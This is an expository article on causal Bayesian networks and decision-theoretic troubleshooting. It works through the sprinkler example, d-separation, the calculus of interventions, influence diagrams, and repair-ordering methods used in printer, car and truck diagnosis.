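# Causal Bayesian networks for prediction, diagnosis and decision in artificial agents

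## What a causal Bayesian network is and how an agent calculates with it

A Bayesian network is a compact description of a set of uncertain quantities. It consists of a graph, whose arrows connect the variables and never lead back to where they started, and a probability table for each variable. Together the tables fix the probability of every combination of values. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also stand for mechanisms, so an arrow from rain to wet pavement means that rain is part of what makes the pavement wet. An agent, whether a person or a program, can use such a network to predict what will happen, work back from a symptom to its likely cause, and compare the results of untried actions. The most common mistake in comparing actions is to confuse the calculation for "I turned the sprinkler on" with the one for "I saw that the sprinkler was on", which looks nearly the same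 but gives a different answer.

The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing causes as arrows by 1921, and economists and sociologists later adopted his method, path analysis. Decision analysts added the agent's own choices to the graph and called the result an influence diagram. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) dates the first use to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that had too many scenarios for an ordinary decision tree. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published a scheme for updating probabilities along the links of a tree-shaped network in 1982, and designers of expert systems adopted Bayesian networks because they needed to reason from causes to effects and from effects to causes, as Pearl (2014) recounts in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic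 and Causal Reasoning*. The rule for calculating the effect of an action came in the early 1990s. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first presented in 1994, Pearl (2013) treats his version as a special case of a theorem that Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published in 1993, and notes that the statistician Stephen Fienberg conjectured the same formula in a seminar in 1991.

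### The sprinkler network

Pearl often uses the example of a pavement beside a lawn. The season affects whether it rains, and also whether the sprinkler is on, because the owner waters more in the dry season. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet. The graph has four variables and four arrows: season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → pavement and sprinkler → pavement. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are all the variables you can reach by following arrows out of it. The numbers here are invented and describe a day picked at random.

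| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dry season | none | 0.5 |
| Rain | season | 0.1 in the dry season, 0.6 in the wet season |
| Sprinkler on | season | 0.7 in the dry season, 0.1 in the wet season |
| Wet pavement | rain, sprinkler | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with only one, 0 with neither |

The product formula turns the tables into a joint distribution, that is, a probability for each complete state of affairs:

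P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Here that means

P(season, rain, sprinkler, pavement) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(pavement | rain, sprinkler)

A dry-season day with no rain, the sprinkler on and a wet pavement therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 28%. The tables hold nine numbers, whereas a full list of the sixteen possible states would need fifteen separate numbers. The difference grows quickly as variables are added. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers, whereas the full list would need about a billion.

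To predict an event, the agent adds up the probabilities of the states in which it occurs. The pavement is wet with probability 66% in the dry season and 58% in the wet season, and since the seasons are equally likely, the overall probability is 62%. The pavement is wet more often in the dry season because of the sprinkler. This calculation can be done on paper for four variables, but updating probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all networks. Pearl notes that the computation required by the standard exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster of variables they have to handle together. When the clusters get too big, programs use approximations such as random simulation.

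### Diagnosis, and which facts bear on which

Suppose it is the wet season and the agent sees a wet pavement. Before looking, it gave rain a probability of 60%. In the wet season, rain and a wet pavement occur together with probability 0.545, and the pavement is wet for any reason with probability 0.581. Dividing the first by the second gives a 94% probability that it rained.

If the agent then learns that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain drops from 94% to 62%, almost back to its initial value. The wet pavement was evidence of rain only because something had to have caused it, and the sprinkler now explains it. This is called explaining away. If the agent had instead learned that the sprinkler was off, rain would have become certain, because nothing else in this network wets the pavement.

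Rain and the sprinkler do not affect each other. In the wet season, an agent that knows nothing about the pavement should give rain a probability of 60% whether the sprinkler is on or off. The two become connected when the agent learns about the pavement. The general rule for when this happens depends on how two arrows meet at a variable.

In a chain, such as season → rain → pavement, the two ends depend on each other until the agent learns the middle variable. A fork, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, behaves the same way. A running sprinkler suggests the dry season and so makes rain less likely, but it adds no information about rain once the agent knows the season. In a collider, such as rain → pavement ← sprinkler, both arrows point to the middle variable, and the two ends are independent along this path until the agent learns that variable or one of its descendants. Pearl's version of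 the example has a fifth variable, whether the pavement is slippery, and a report that somebody slipped makes rain and sprinkler dependent as a wet pavement does, though less strongly.

The d-separation rule combines these cases. A path between two variables can follow links with or against the arrows. Let Z be the set of variables whose values the agent knows. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z whatever the probabilities in the tables.

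Two paths connect rain and the sprinkler, one through the season and one through the pavement. Knowing the season blocks the first path, while the second is blocked unless the agent knows the state of the pavement. Checking which paths are blocked takes time proportional to the number of arrows, so a program can find out what is relevant to a question before it does any arithmetic. The rule also finds every independence that the graph guarantees. Particular tables can contain others by coincidence, but *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, points out that a slight change to the numbers destroys them.

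### Seeing the sprinkler on and turning it on

The calculations so far do not require the arrows to be causal, but predicting the effects of actions does. In Pearl's example, a low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm, but not if someone has pushed the needle to low. Ordinary conditioning on the low reading would treat both cases the same way.

The same is true of the sprinkler. It is on 40% of days, and seven-eighths of those days fall in the dry season, so an agent that sees it running should lower the chance of rain from 35% to 16%. If the agent turns the sprinkler on itself, it learns nothing about the season, so the chance of rain should stay at 35%.

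The notation do(sprinkler = on) marks the second case. The formula for it follows from thinking of each table as the summary of a mechanism, which takes the values of the parents, adds some random disturbance and produces a value for the variable. Turning the sprinkler on by hand overrides one mechanism, the owner's habit of watering by season. It leaves alone the weather's dependence on the season and the way in which water wets pavement. In the product formula the overridden mechanism is a single factor, P(sprinkler | season). Delete it, set the sprinkler to "on" wherever else it appears, and what remains is the distribution after the action:

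P(season, rain, pavement | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(pavement | rain, sprinkler = on)

States in which the sprinkler is off get probability zero. For any network, the joint distribution after do(X = x) is the product of all the factors except the one for X, with X held at x. Deleting that factor corresponds to cutting the arrows into X on the graph. Dividing the original joint probability of each state in which X = x by P(x | parents of X) gives the same result. Dry-season days with the sprinkler on are common in the records because the owner waters then, so the formula divides their probability by 0.7. It divides the probability of the rarer wet-season days with the sprinkler on by 0.1, which scales them up more and restores each season's original probability.

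The difference matters more when the sprinkler is off. The pavement is then wet 9% of the time in the dry season and 54% of the time in the wet season, since only rain can wet it. An agent that sees the sprinkler off should give the wet season a probability of 75%, so the weighted average of 9% and 54% is 43%. If the agent turns the sprinkler off itself, the within-season figures are the same but the seasons keep their even odds, so the average is 31.5%.

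| Sprinkler | Chance of rain | Chance of wet pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Seen on | 16% | 91% |
| Turned on | 35% | 93% |
| Seen off | 47.5% | 43% |
| Turned off | 35% | 31.5% |

Comparing days when the sprinkler happened to be on with days when it happened to be off would give an estimated effect of 49 percentage points, but the real effect is 62. The comparison underestimates the effect because the owner tends to water when rain is scarce, so rain often supplies the water on days when the sprinkler is off. A different watering habit could cause an overestimate.

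Adjusting for the season means averaging the within-season figures, weighted by how common each season is overall rather than among days with the sprinkler off. This doesn't require an experiment, since every number in the sum comes from passive records. If nobody had recorded the season, adjusting for rain would give the same answer, because rain blocks the only other path from sprinkler to pavement. If no suitable variable was recorded, the effect may not be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the records together do not determine it.

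An action can change only the descendants of the variable it sets, so turning on the sprinkler does not affect the weather. Once the agent knows the values of a variable's parents, setting that variable and observing it have the same implications for every other variable. If the agent knows it is the dry season, for example, the pavement is equally likely to be wet whether someone turned the sprinkler on or the agent merely saw that it was on. Pearl shows this by giving the sprinkler an extra parent, a variable that is normally "idle" and otherwise forces the sprinkler on or off. Ordinary conditioning on this variable, rather than on the sprinkler's state, reproduces the formula for actions. Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened on a day that in fact went differently, generally need more information than the probability tables contain.

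### The same predictions from a reversed arrow

The formula deletes arrows, so their direction matters, but probabilities alone often do not determine it. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the example of fire and smoke. A network with an arrow from smoke to fire can match every probability of the network with the arrow from fire to smoke, even though clearing the smoke will not put out the fire.

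Two networks with opposite arrows between the season and the sprinkler can give the same joint probabilities. In the original network, the arrow runs from the season to the sprinkler. The season is dry with probability 0.5, and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.7 in the dry season and 0.1 in the wet. In the second network, the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the season. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.4, and the season is dry with probability 0.875 when the sprinkler is on and 0.25 when it is off. Both networks give a probability of 35% to a dry season with the sprinkler on, 15% to a dry season with it off, 5% to a wet season with it on and 45% to a wet season with it off, so no amount of observing the season and the sprinkler could distinguish the two networks.

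To calculate the effect of turning the sprinkler on, the agent cuts the arrow into the sprinkler in the original network, which leaves the probability of the dry season at 50%. The sprinkler has no parents in the reversed network, so there is no arrow to cut, and the calculated probability is 87.5%.

The season → sprinkler arrow can also be reversed in the full network without changing which distributions the network can represent. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs can represent exactly the same distributions when they have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked parents, and this reversal changes neither. In the reversed network, turning the sprinkler on lowers the chance of rain to 16%, the same figure the correct network gives for merely seeing it on. An agent that conditions on its own action as if it were an observation is in effect using the reversed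 network, in which the sprinkler influences the season.

The direction of an arrow therefore has to come from something outside the joint distribution. Pearl suggests asking which variable responds to which. *Probabilistic Causal Models* offers a test that an agent could carry out. A table describes a mechanism if its probabilities are the same when someone sets the parents as when someone observes them. The probability that a light is on given that its switch is up passes this test. The probability that the switch is up given that the light is off fails if the light can go off for other reasons, because turning the light off by unscrewing the bulb doesn't move the switch. An agent can also learn some arrows from data, under further assumptions.

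### Changing a mechanism without fixing the value

A soft intervention changes the mechanism that produces a variable without fixing the variable's value. For example, instead of forcing a sprinkler on, its owner might reprogram the timer or ask the gardener to water less. The calculation is almost the same as for forcing the sprinkler on, except that the agent replaces the old factor with a new one instead of deleting it. If the owner halves the probability that the sprinkler is on in the dry season, from 0.7 to 0.35, and leaves the wet season unchanged, the probability of a wet pavement falls from 62% to 48%.

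The new mechanism can also have different parents. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes a functional intervention, in which the variable becomes a fixed function of its new parents, from a stochastic one, in which it follows a new probability distribution given them. Both replace the old incoming arrows with new ones. Suppose the owner installs a rain sensor that runs the sprinkler exactly when it is not raining. An arrow from rain to the sprinkler replaces the arrow from the season. The pavement is now wet 90% of the time, compared with 93% when the sprinkler is always on, and the sprinkler runs on only 65% of days. The new graph must still be free of cycles. Controlling the sprinkler with a sensor that measures the pavement's wetness would create a cycle, and modelling it would require splitting the pavement into two variables, earlier and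 later.

Writers do not quite agree on what counts as a "soft" intervention. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) allows the new table to have different parents from the old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) reserves the term for interventions that leave the existing arrows in place. In its example, researchers who want to find out whether a higher income keeps parolees from reoffending might pay a regular sum to a randomly chosen group. The payment shifts income, but savings, job training and family help still influence it. Many real policies work this way, and hardly any set a variable outright.

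### Choosing by expected utility

To choose between actions an agent also needs a measure of how good each outcome is, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the weights should come from the network after the intervention:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | do(a)) × U(outcome)

Suppose that a wet pavement is worth 10 to the owner, because it keeps the dust down, and that a day's watering costs 5.5. Turning the sprinkler on gives an expected value of 9.3 − 5.5 = 3.8, and turning it off gives 3.15, so the owner should water. If the owner uses the figures for seeing instead of the figures for doing, "on" scores 9.1 − 5.5 = 3.6 and "off" scores 4.3, so the owner leaves the sprinkler off. "Off" scores too high here because most days with the sprinkler off were in the wet season, when rain wet the pavement,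 and switching the sprinkler off does not make rain more likely.

The mistake can be starker when the action has no effect on the outcome the agent fears. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days but cannot tell when she has it. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana from 10% to 90%, and her chance of a migraine by the same amount. Bananas do not cause migraines. Eating a banana has a utility of 1 for her, and a migraine has a utility of −20. If she conditions on her choice, the chance of a migraine is 65% with the banana and 12% without it. The expected utilities are then about −12 and −2.4, which favors abstaining. If she treats eating the banana as an intervention, the chance of a migraine is 26% either way. The expected utilities are then −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without it, which favors eating it. Philosophers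 still argue over whether agents are always entitled to treat their own choices as interventions.

An influence diagram adds an agent's decisions to the graph. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines the causal version as a causal Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node, decision nodes and utility nodes. At a decision node, a policy picks an action based on what the agent has observed. The values of the utility nodes are the agent's score. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call the arrows into a decision node "information links" because they show what the agent knows when it decides. A decision node has no probability table until a policy supplies one. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility. Choosing a policy is therefore choosing a soft intervention on the decision.

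The owner can use the diagram to calculate how much an observation is worth. With no information links, the best policy is to water every day, which yields an expected utility of 3.8 a day. With a link from season to sprinkler, the best policy is to water only in the dry season, which yields 4.5, so knowing the season is worth about 0.7 a day. With a link from rain instead, the best policy is the rain sensor's, which waters exactly when it isn't raining and yields 5.4. The graph alone shows that an owner who can see the rain gains nothing from also knowing the season, because rain and the decision together d-separate the season from everything that affects the owner's utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, this test finds every observation that the graph alone can show to be worthless. In their example, an applicant's high school is useful to a program that predicts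 university applicants' grades, but gender is not, because they assume it has no effect on the grade.

In influence diagrams as decision analysts first used them, arrows outside the decisions did not have to be causal. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, consider ordinary influence diagrams inadequate for representing causal dependence and propose a special form that fixes this. Pearl's objection was more practical: if actions exist only as nodes, the modeller has to think of each one in advance. Someone diagnosing a circuit would need an action node for every component that anyone might replace, whereas a causal network of the circuit already contains the effects of replacing any of them.

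An agent's choices can also reveal its causal model. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem about an agent that is told which intervention is in force and responds to each local intervention with a policy of low regret, where regret is the gap in utility between the agent's policy and the best one available. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet certain regularity conditions, this behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters to the agent's utility, and the model is exact when the regret is zero. In the sprinkler example, suppose somebody could set the chance of rain at will and told the owner what it was. With the utilities above, an owner who cannot see the rain should water only when that chance is below about 43%. An observer who knows the utilities and finds this switching point learns something about the owner's table for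 wet pavement.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The arithmetic is exact. Whether it describes the lawn depends on assumptions that the tables cannot vouch for.

The network has to include every common cause of two or more of its variables. If it left out a regional drought that affected both the rain and the owner's use of the sprinkler, knowing the season would no longer make the rain and the sprinkler independent, and the product formula would be wrong. When no common cause is missing, each variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are known. This is called the causal Markov condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views of it. Pearl derives it mathematically from the assumptions that each variable is a function of its parents and a disturbance, and that the disturbances are independent of one another. Adding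 variables until that is roughly true is part of building the model. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition more as an empirical assumption, and argue that anyone who trusts a randomised trial already assumes a special case of it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that it must hold where causes are genuinely indeterministic.

A network that includes the right causes can still fail if it records them too coarsely. If it records the season only as "dry" or "wet", but rain and watering both depend on the month, then a sprinkler that is off during the wet season still makes the wetter months more likely. Rain and the sprinkler therefore remain dependent even when the season is known. Variables that overlap by definition cause a similar problem, because two totals that share a component will be correlated even though neither causes the other.

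The next assumption, modularity, is that one mechanism can change while the others stay as they are. If a tent covers the pavement, rain no longer reaches it. The modeller deletes the arrow from rain to the pavement, leaves the season, the weather and the sprinkler alone, and gets a 36% chance of a wet pavement from tables that nobody made with tents in mind. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily causal* argued that modularity is most of what makes causal models useful in practice, because small changes to one network can represent many different days, such as one with the sprinkler disconnected and another with a tarpaulin up. But modularity can fail in ordinary ways. If the sprinkler runs every day, it may empty the tank, and then 0.9 is the wrong probability that running it wets the pavement.

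Finally, the intervention must act directly on its target and on nothing else. If the only way to start the sprinkler is to open a valve that also leaks onto the pavement, do(sprinkler = on) does not describe what the owner did. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that this requirement raises a deeper problem than carelessness. In their opening dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that fixing B at 5 will leave A as it was. Omar does something that fixes B at 5 and finds that A is now stuck at 1. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries again and gets the result she predicted, she takes it as confirmation.

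Her standard is circular. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when A keeps its old distribution, the prediction comes true even if B causes A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that on this reading, every causal Bayesian network that fits the passive records also agrees with the result of every experiment, including the network in which the sprinkler causes the season. They then list four demands on how to match actions with interventions. An action that behaves like a given intervention should count as that intervention. No action should count as two interventions with different results. The matching should not depend on which other interventions are being considered. An action that creates new dependencies between the variables should not count as an intervention. Each demand sounds reasonable, but together they force the circular reading for every action that changes anything.

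So at least one has to be given up. One option is to give up the first and count an action only as a clean intervention, under which the variable it sets no longer depends on its parents. Some experimental results then can't be explained away, so experiments can refute a wrong network. In everyday work, experimental protocols and background knowledge serve much the same purpose, usually without anyone saying so. Before looking at the pavement, the owner of the sprinkler needs some reason to believe that the switch controls only the sprinkler. The wiring would be reason enough if the switch connects only to the pump.

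## A printer troubleshooter: finding a fault and choosing the repair

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft researchers David Heckerman, Jack Breese and Koos Rommelse built a program to help people whose documents would not print. It used a Bayesian network of possible causes, such as an offline printer, a bad network connection or a corrupt driver file. The program looked for the quickest way to get the printer working, which can mean checking an unlikely fault first because ruling it out takes only a few seconds. Most earlier diagnostic programs aimed instead to identify the fault.

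The 1995 article *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* reports that help desks cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Microsoft released a print troubleshooter the same year with the Windows 95 resource kit, a collection of support tools. According to its accompanying text file, *Windows 95 Enhanced Print Troubleshooter* (1995), the program draws up a new list of recommended steps after every answer the user gives. In *Bayes net diagnostics in Windows 98*, Breese (1998) announced 15 more troubleshooters, which covered fonts and networking as well as printing. Microsoft's product support staff had written all the models, so the method evidently didn't need a researcher to fill in the tables.

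### Faults that act independently

A full probability table for "the document prints" needs an entry for every combination of faults. With ten yes-or-no faults that is 1,024 entries, most of them for combinations that no support engineer has ever seen. The troubleshooter relied on a shortcut called noisy-OR. Each fault that is present has its own chance of stopping the printer, whatever the other faults do, and the document gets through only if every one of them fails to stop it:

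P(no effect) = (1 − q₀) × product of (1 − qᵢ) over the causes that are present

Here qᵢ is the chance that cause i produces the effect by itself. The leak probability, q₀, is the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present, so it covers causes the modeller left out. Suppose a corrupt driver prevents printing 90% of the time, a loose cable prevents it 80% of the time, and the leak is 1%. With both faults present, a document prints with probability 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2%. Ten faults now need eleven numbers, one for each fault and one for the leak, and an engineer can estimate each fault's number by considering that fault alone.

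The table for wet pavement in the sprinkler network was already a noisy-OR with no leak. Rain and the sprinkler each fail to wet the pavement 10% of the time, so together they fail 1% of the time. The idea is older than Bayesian networks. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013), which Heckerman first presented in 1993, cites versions going back to 1961. Noisy-OR doesn't suit some machines, such as a device with a backup power supply. The device stops only when both supplies fail, and no noisy-OR of the two faults can represent that.

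To plan repairs, the program needs the probability that each repair will work. This can be lower than the probability that the component is faulty, because a loose cable that still makes contact is a fault but does not stop the printer. Suppose that on a given day fault A stops the printer with probability 5%, fault B with probability 3% and fault C with probability 2%. The chance that at least one fault stops the printer is 9.7%. Once the printer has stopped, the probabilities that A, B and C are stopping it are therefore 51.6%, 31.0% and 20.6%.

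These probabilities add up to 103% because two faults can occur together. The planner assumes that exactly one component is responsible (the single-fault assumption) and rescales the probabilities to 50%, 30% and 20%. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse prove that under noisy-OR and the single-fault assumption, the chance that repairing a component will work equals the chance that the component is responsible for the failure. They argue that the single-fault assumption is usually close to the truth, since two components rarely fail at about the same time.

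### Which repair to try first

Suppose that repairing A costs 10, B costs 3 and C costs 8, and that the user checks the printer after each repair and stops when it works. The expected cost of repair is the cost of the first repair, plus the cost of the second times the chance of needing it, and so on. For the order B, A, C it is

3 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.6

Starting with the most probable fault is more expensive, and so is starting with the cheapest repairs.

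| Order | How chosen | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | probability divided by cost | 11.6 |
| A, B, C | probability alone | 13.1 |
| B, C, A | cost alone | 13.6 |

The best order always starts with the highest ratio of probability to cost, which is 0.1 for B, 0.05 for A and 0.025 for C. To see why, take any two neighbouring repairs in a plan, j and k, and let R be the chance that the printer is still broken when the user reaches them. Doing j first costs R × Cⱼ for the first repair and (R − pⱼ) × Cₖ for the second. Doing k first costs R × Cₖ and then (R − pₖ) × Cⱼ. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves

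pₖCⱼ − pⱼCₖ

Everything before and after the pair costs the same in either order. So j should come before k when pⱼ/Cⱼ is greater than pₖ/Cₖ, and swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order lowers the plan's cost. In the example, swapping A and B reduces the cost by 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, from 13.1 to 11.6.

This proof is from Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, which dates from 1988. They also compared the rule with the habits of motorcycle mechanics. Two experienced mechanics gave the order in which they would check the possible causes of five symptoms, and estimated how long each check takes and how likely each cause is. For an engine that idles badly, one mechanic would check for a clogged jet before an air leak. He estimated that the jet takes 30 minutes to check and is the cause 10% of the time,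 while the leak takes 15 minutes and is the cause 53% of the time. His order would take 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 minutes for the ratio rule's order.

The rule cut the expected time by 14% over all five symptoms and both mechanics, and it kept its advantage unless the estimates were off by a factor of about 2.5. These results were calculated from the mechanics' own figures, not from timed repairs. Kalagnanam and Henrion acknowledge that the mechanics may not have been trying to save time, since a longer diagnosis earns more money if the customer doesn't find it unreasonable. When Kalagnanam and Henrion showed them the new sequences, one mechanic agreed that his were worse, but the other preferred his own because they followed the causal path through the engine.

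The rule can be extended to cover inspections and calls to a technician. If a component can be inspected before it is repaired, the rule uses the cost of inspection instead of the cost of repair, because the user will pay for the one necessary repair in any order. A technician charges a fixed fee and always succeeds, so the planner treats the call as a repair with a success probability of 1. If the technician charges 12, the call's ratio is 0.083, and the user should still try B first. If that fails, A has a probability of 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and its ratio of 0.071 is lower than the technician's, so the user should call the technician. This plan costs 11.4 on average, slightly less than trying all three repairs.

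### When a test is worth its cost

A user can also gather evidence that doesn't repair anything, such as checking whether other programs can print. To decide whether a test is worthwhile, the planner works out the best repair order after each possible result and averages the costs:

expected cost with a test = cost of the test + sum over results of P(result) × expected cost of repair after that result

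Suppose that a test shows for certain whether A is the fault. A has a probability of 50%, and its repair costs 10. If A is not the fault, B has a probability of 60% and C of 40%, so the user tries B and then, if necessary, C, at an expected cost of 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. The expected repair cost with the test is the average of 10 and 6.2, which is 8.1, compared with 11.6 without it. The difference, 3.5, is the value of the information, and the user should run the test if it costs less than that. A test has no value if the user would follow the same plan whatever the result, even if the result changes the probabilities a lot.

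A device with only five components and three available tests gives a decision tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints, so the planner looks one step ahead instead of comparing every possible sequence of tests, repairs and service calls. It calculates the expected cost of going straight to repairs and, for each test, the expected cost of doing that test first and then going to repairs. It recommends the first step of the cheapest plan, updates the probabilities with the result, and repeats the calculation. Because it evaluates each test as if no other tests would follow, it can miss a pair of tests that are informative only in combination.

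Heckerman and colleagues simulated a car that won't start to measure how much these shortcuts add to the cost of repair. They drew 1,000 breakdowns at random from their network and compared three ways of repairing each one. Repairs cost an average of $154 with their planner, $298 with a fixed order that started with the parts cheapest to inspect, and $457 with a random order. If the cause had been known in advance, the average would have been $127, so the shortcuts added at most $27 per breakdown on average. However, the breakdowns came from the same network that the planner used, so the simulation could not test what happens when the network is wrong. The fixed order was also a weak baseline because it ignored probabilities.

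### A fuel gauge after a visit to the petrol station

The planner has to update its network after each repair, which is difficult with an ordinary Bayesian network. Heckerman and colleagues use a car's fuel gauge to illustrate the problem. The numbers in this version are invented. The tank is empty with probability 10%. The gauge works with probability 97%, is stuck on "empty" with probability 2% and is stuck on "not empty" with probability 1%. The driver sees the gauge read "empty" and fills the tank. What is the probability that the gauge now reads "not empty"?

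An ordinary network has one node for the fuel and one for the gauge. If the driver buys petrol and the program changes the fuel to "not empty" but keeps the old "empty" reading, only a gauge stuck on "empty" fits both facts. The program then wrongly infers that the gauge is certainly broken.

If the program instead deleted the old reading, it would calculate a 98% chance of a correct reading, made up of 97% for a sound gauge and 1% for a gauge that always shows "not empty". This is too high, because the old reading was evidence about the gauge. A gauge stuck on "empty" shows "empty" every day, whereas a sound gauge shows it only when the tank is empty, so seeing "empty" should make the driver more suspicious of the gauge.

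We get the right answer by listing the ways the gauge could have read "empty" before the driver filled the tank. Either the gauge was sound and the tank was empty, with probability 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.097, or the gauge was stuck on "empty", with probability 0.02. The probability that the gauge was sound is therefore 0.097 / 0.117, or 83%. Filling the tank does not mend or break the gauge, so the probability that it now correctly reads "not empty" is also 83%.

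The formula for interventions is not enough here by itself, because it gives the probabilities after an action on a car the driver knows nothing about yet. Here the driver has already seen something that the action will change.

### Two copies that share their mechanisms

To calculate the 83% automatically, the program builds a network with a fuel node and a gauge node for before the repair, and another pair for after it. A fifth node represents the mechanism that links fuel to gauge, which can be "sound", "stuck on empty", "stuck on not empty" or, for completeness, "backwards". Each gauge node is a fixed function of the fuel at that time and the mechanism, so the mechanism node represents all the uncertainty about how the gauge responds to fuel. Both gauge nodes depend on this same mechanism node, so evidence about the gauge before the repair also applies afterwards.

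The program enters the old reading in the "before" copy. In the "after" copy, it cuts any arrows into the fuel node and sets the node to "not empty". An ordinary updating algorithm then gives 83% for the new reading. In a larger network, the program copies only the variables that the action can affect, so a component that nobody touches has a single node.

Heckerman and colleagues called this a response network. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013), first presented in 1996, renamed it a persistence network because the mechanism persists through the action. This assumption is a form of modularity and, like other modularity assumptions, can be wrong. For example, a mechanic who jolts the dashboard while refuelling the car may free a stuck gauge.

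A mechanism node can have a very large number of possible values. If a yes-or-no effect has five yes-or-no causes, the causes can combine in 32 ways, and each mechanism has to specify a result for every combination, so there are 2³², or over four billion, possible mechanisms. Noisy-OR avoids this by giving each cause its own mechanism with two values, which determines whether that fault, if present, stops the printer.

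Noisy-OR also determines the probabilities of the mechanisms, which ordinary tables can leave open. The table for the fuel gauge says that the gauge reads "empty" 99% of the time when the tank is empty and 2% of the time when it is not. The probabilities above fit this table, but so does a gauge that is sound with probability 98%, stuck on "empty" with probability 1% and backwards with probability 1%. The chance of a correct reading after refuelling is then 84%. The difference is tiny here, but it can be much larger in other cases.

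Even with noisy-OR, two copies of the network take longer to process than one, so the 1994 planner used only one. After each repair, it deleted the earlier observations of anything downstream of the repaired part. For the fuel gauge, this would give the overconfident 98%. Heckerman and colleagues accepted such errors because they found the plans were still good.

### Printing locally to find out what is wrong

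Experienced troubleshooters often change a machine's setup to test for faults. If a computer can't print on a network printer, the user can try one connected directly to the computer. Success would make a fault in the computer unlikely, while failure would suggest a problem with the driver or something else local. Breese and Heckerman added such experiments to the planner. These experiments need the two-copy network because the failed attempt over the network and the new attempt on a local printer are both evidence about the same faults. In their version, the two copies share the components, but each has its own setup and results.

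In their example, the planner knows only that nothing has come out of the printer. It compares three plans.

| Plan | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Start repairs, first checking that the network printer is on and online | 13.62 minutes |
| Find out where the printer is, then start repairs | 13.71 minutes |
| Try printing locally, then start repairs | 12.98 minutes |

Printing locally has a 42% chance of working. The remaining repairs take an average of 7.07 minutes if it works and 13.83 minutes if it fails. The expected repair time is therefore 10.98 minutes, plus 2 minutes to change the setup and change it back. Asking for the printer's location adds slightly more time than it saves.

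These times are the planner's own forecasts, which depend on the network's probabilities, the estimated duration of each step and the single-fault assumption. To test the feature over whole repair sessions, Breese and Heckerman simulated printing problems. The planner took 13.4 minutes on average when it could suggest changes of setup and 14.4 minutes when it could not, a saving of about 7%. They point out that even a modest saving adds up over millions of printing problems a year. But this simulation, like the one with the car, tested the planner on problems drawn from its own network. The Windows 95 version also left out the feature, and Breese and Heckerman report only that this version was "well received" by users.

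### Repairing a truck without a test drive

The printer planner learns after each repair whether the printer works. For a truck, the same check may require reassembling part of the vehicle and taking it for a drive. *Modeling and Troubleshooting with Interventions Applied to an Auxiliary Truck Braking System*, by Pernestål, Warnquist and Nyberg, presents a planner for a truck's retarder, a hydraulic brake that slows the vehicle without the ordinary brakes. Its network has 22 components and 23 observations, and the mechanic can choose between 70 actions, including taking parts off to reach others. The network allows several faults at once, so the planner must keep track of what may still be broken after a repair that nobody has checked.

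In this truck, one fault can cause another, as when bad oil breaks a gasket while the truck is running. Suppose the gasket is broken in 50% of trucks with bad oil and 5% of trucks with good oil (the numbers are invented). If a mechanic finds bad oil and changes it, the gasket is still broken with probability 50%, because new oil does not mend it. A program that recorded "the oil is good", as though the mechanic had found it that way, would be treating an action as an observation, the same mistake as in the sprinkler example. The probability would fall to 5%, and the planner might send the truck out with a broken gasket.

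The planner of Pernestål and colleagues avoids the mistake by using one network and altering it after each repair. It lists each possible combination of faults with its probability. When the mechanic changes the oil, the planner moves the probability of "bad oil, broken gasket" to "good oil, broken gasket", and does the same for every other combination. It then marks the oil as sound, removes the arrows between the oil and the other components, and clears the old observations that depended on the oil so that the mechanic can make them again. It can remove the arrows because new oil has no effect on the gasket until somebody drives the truck.

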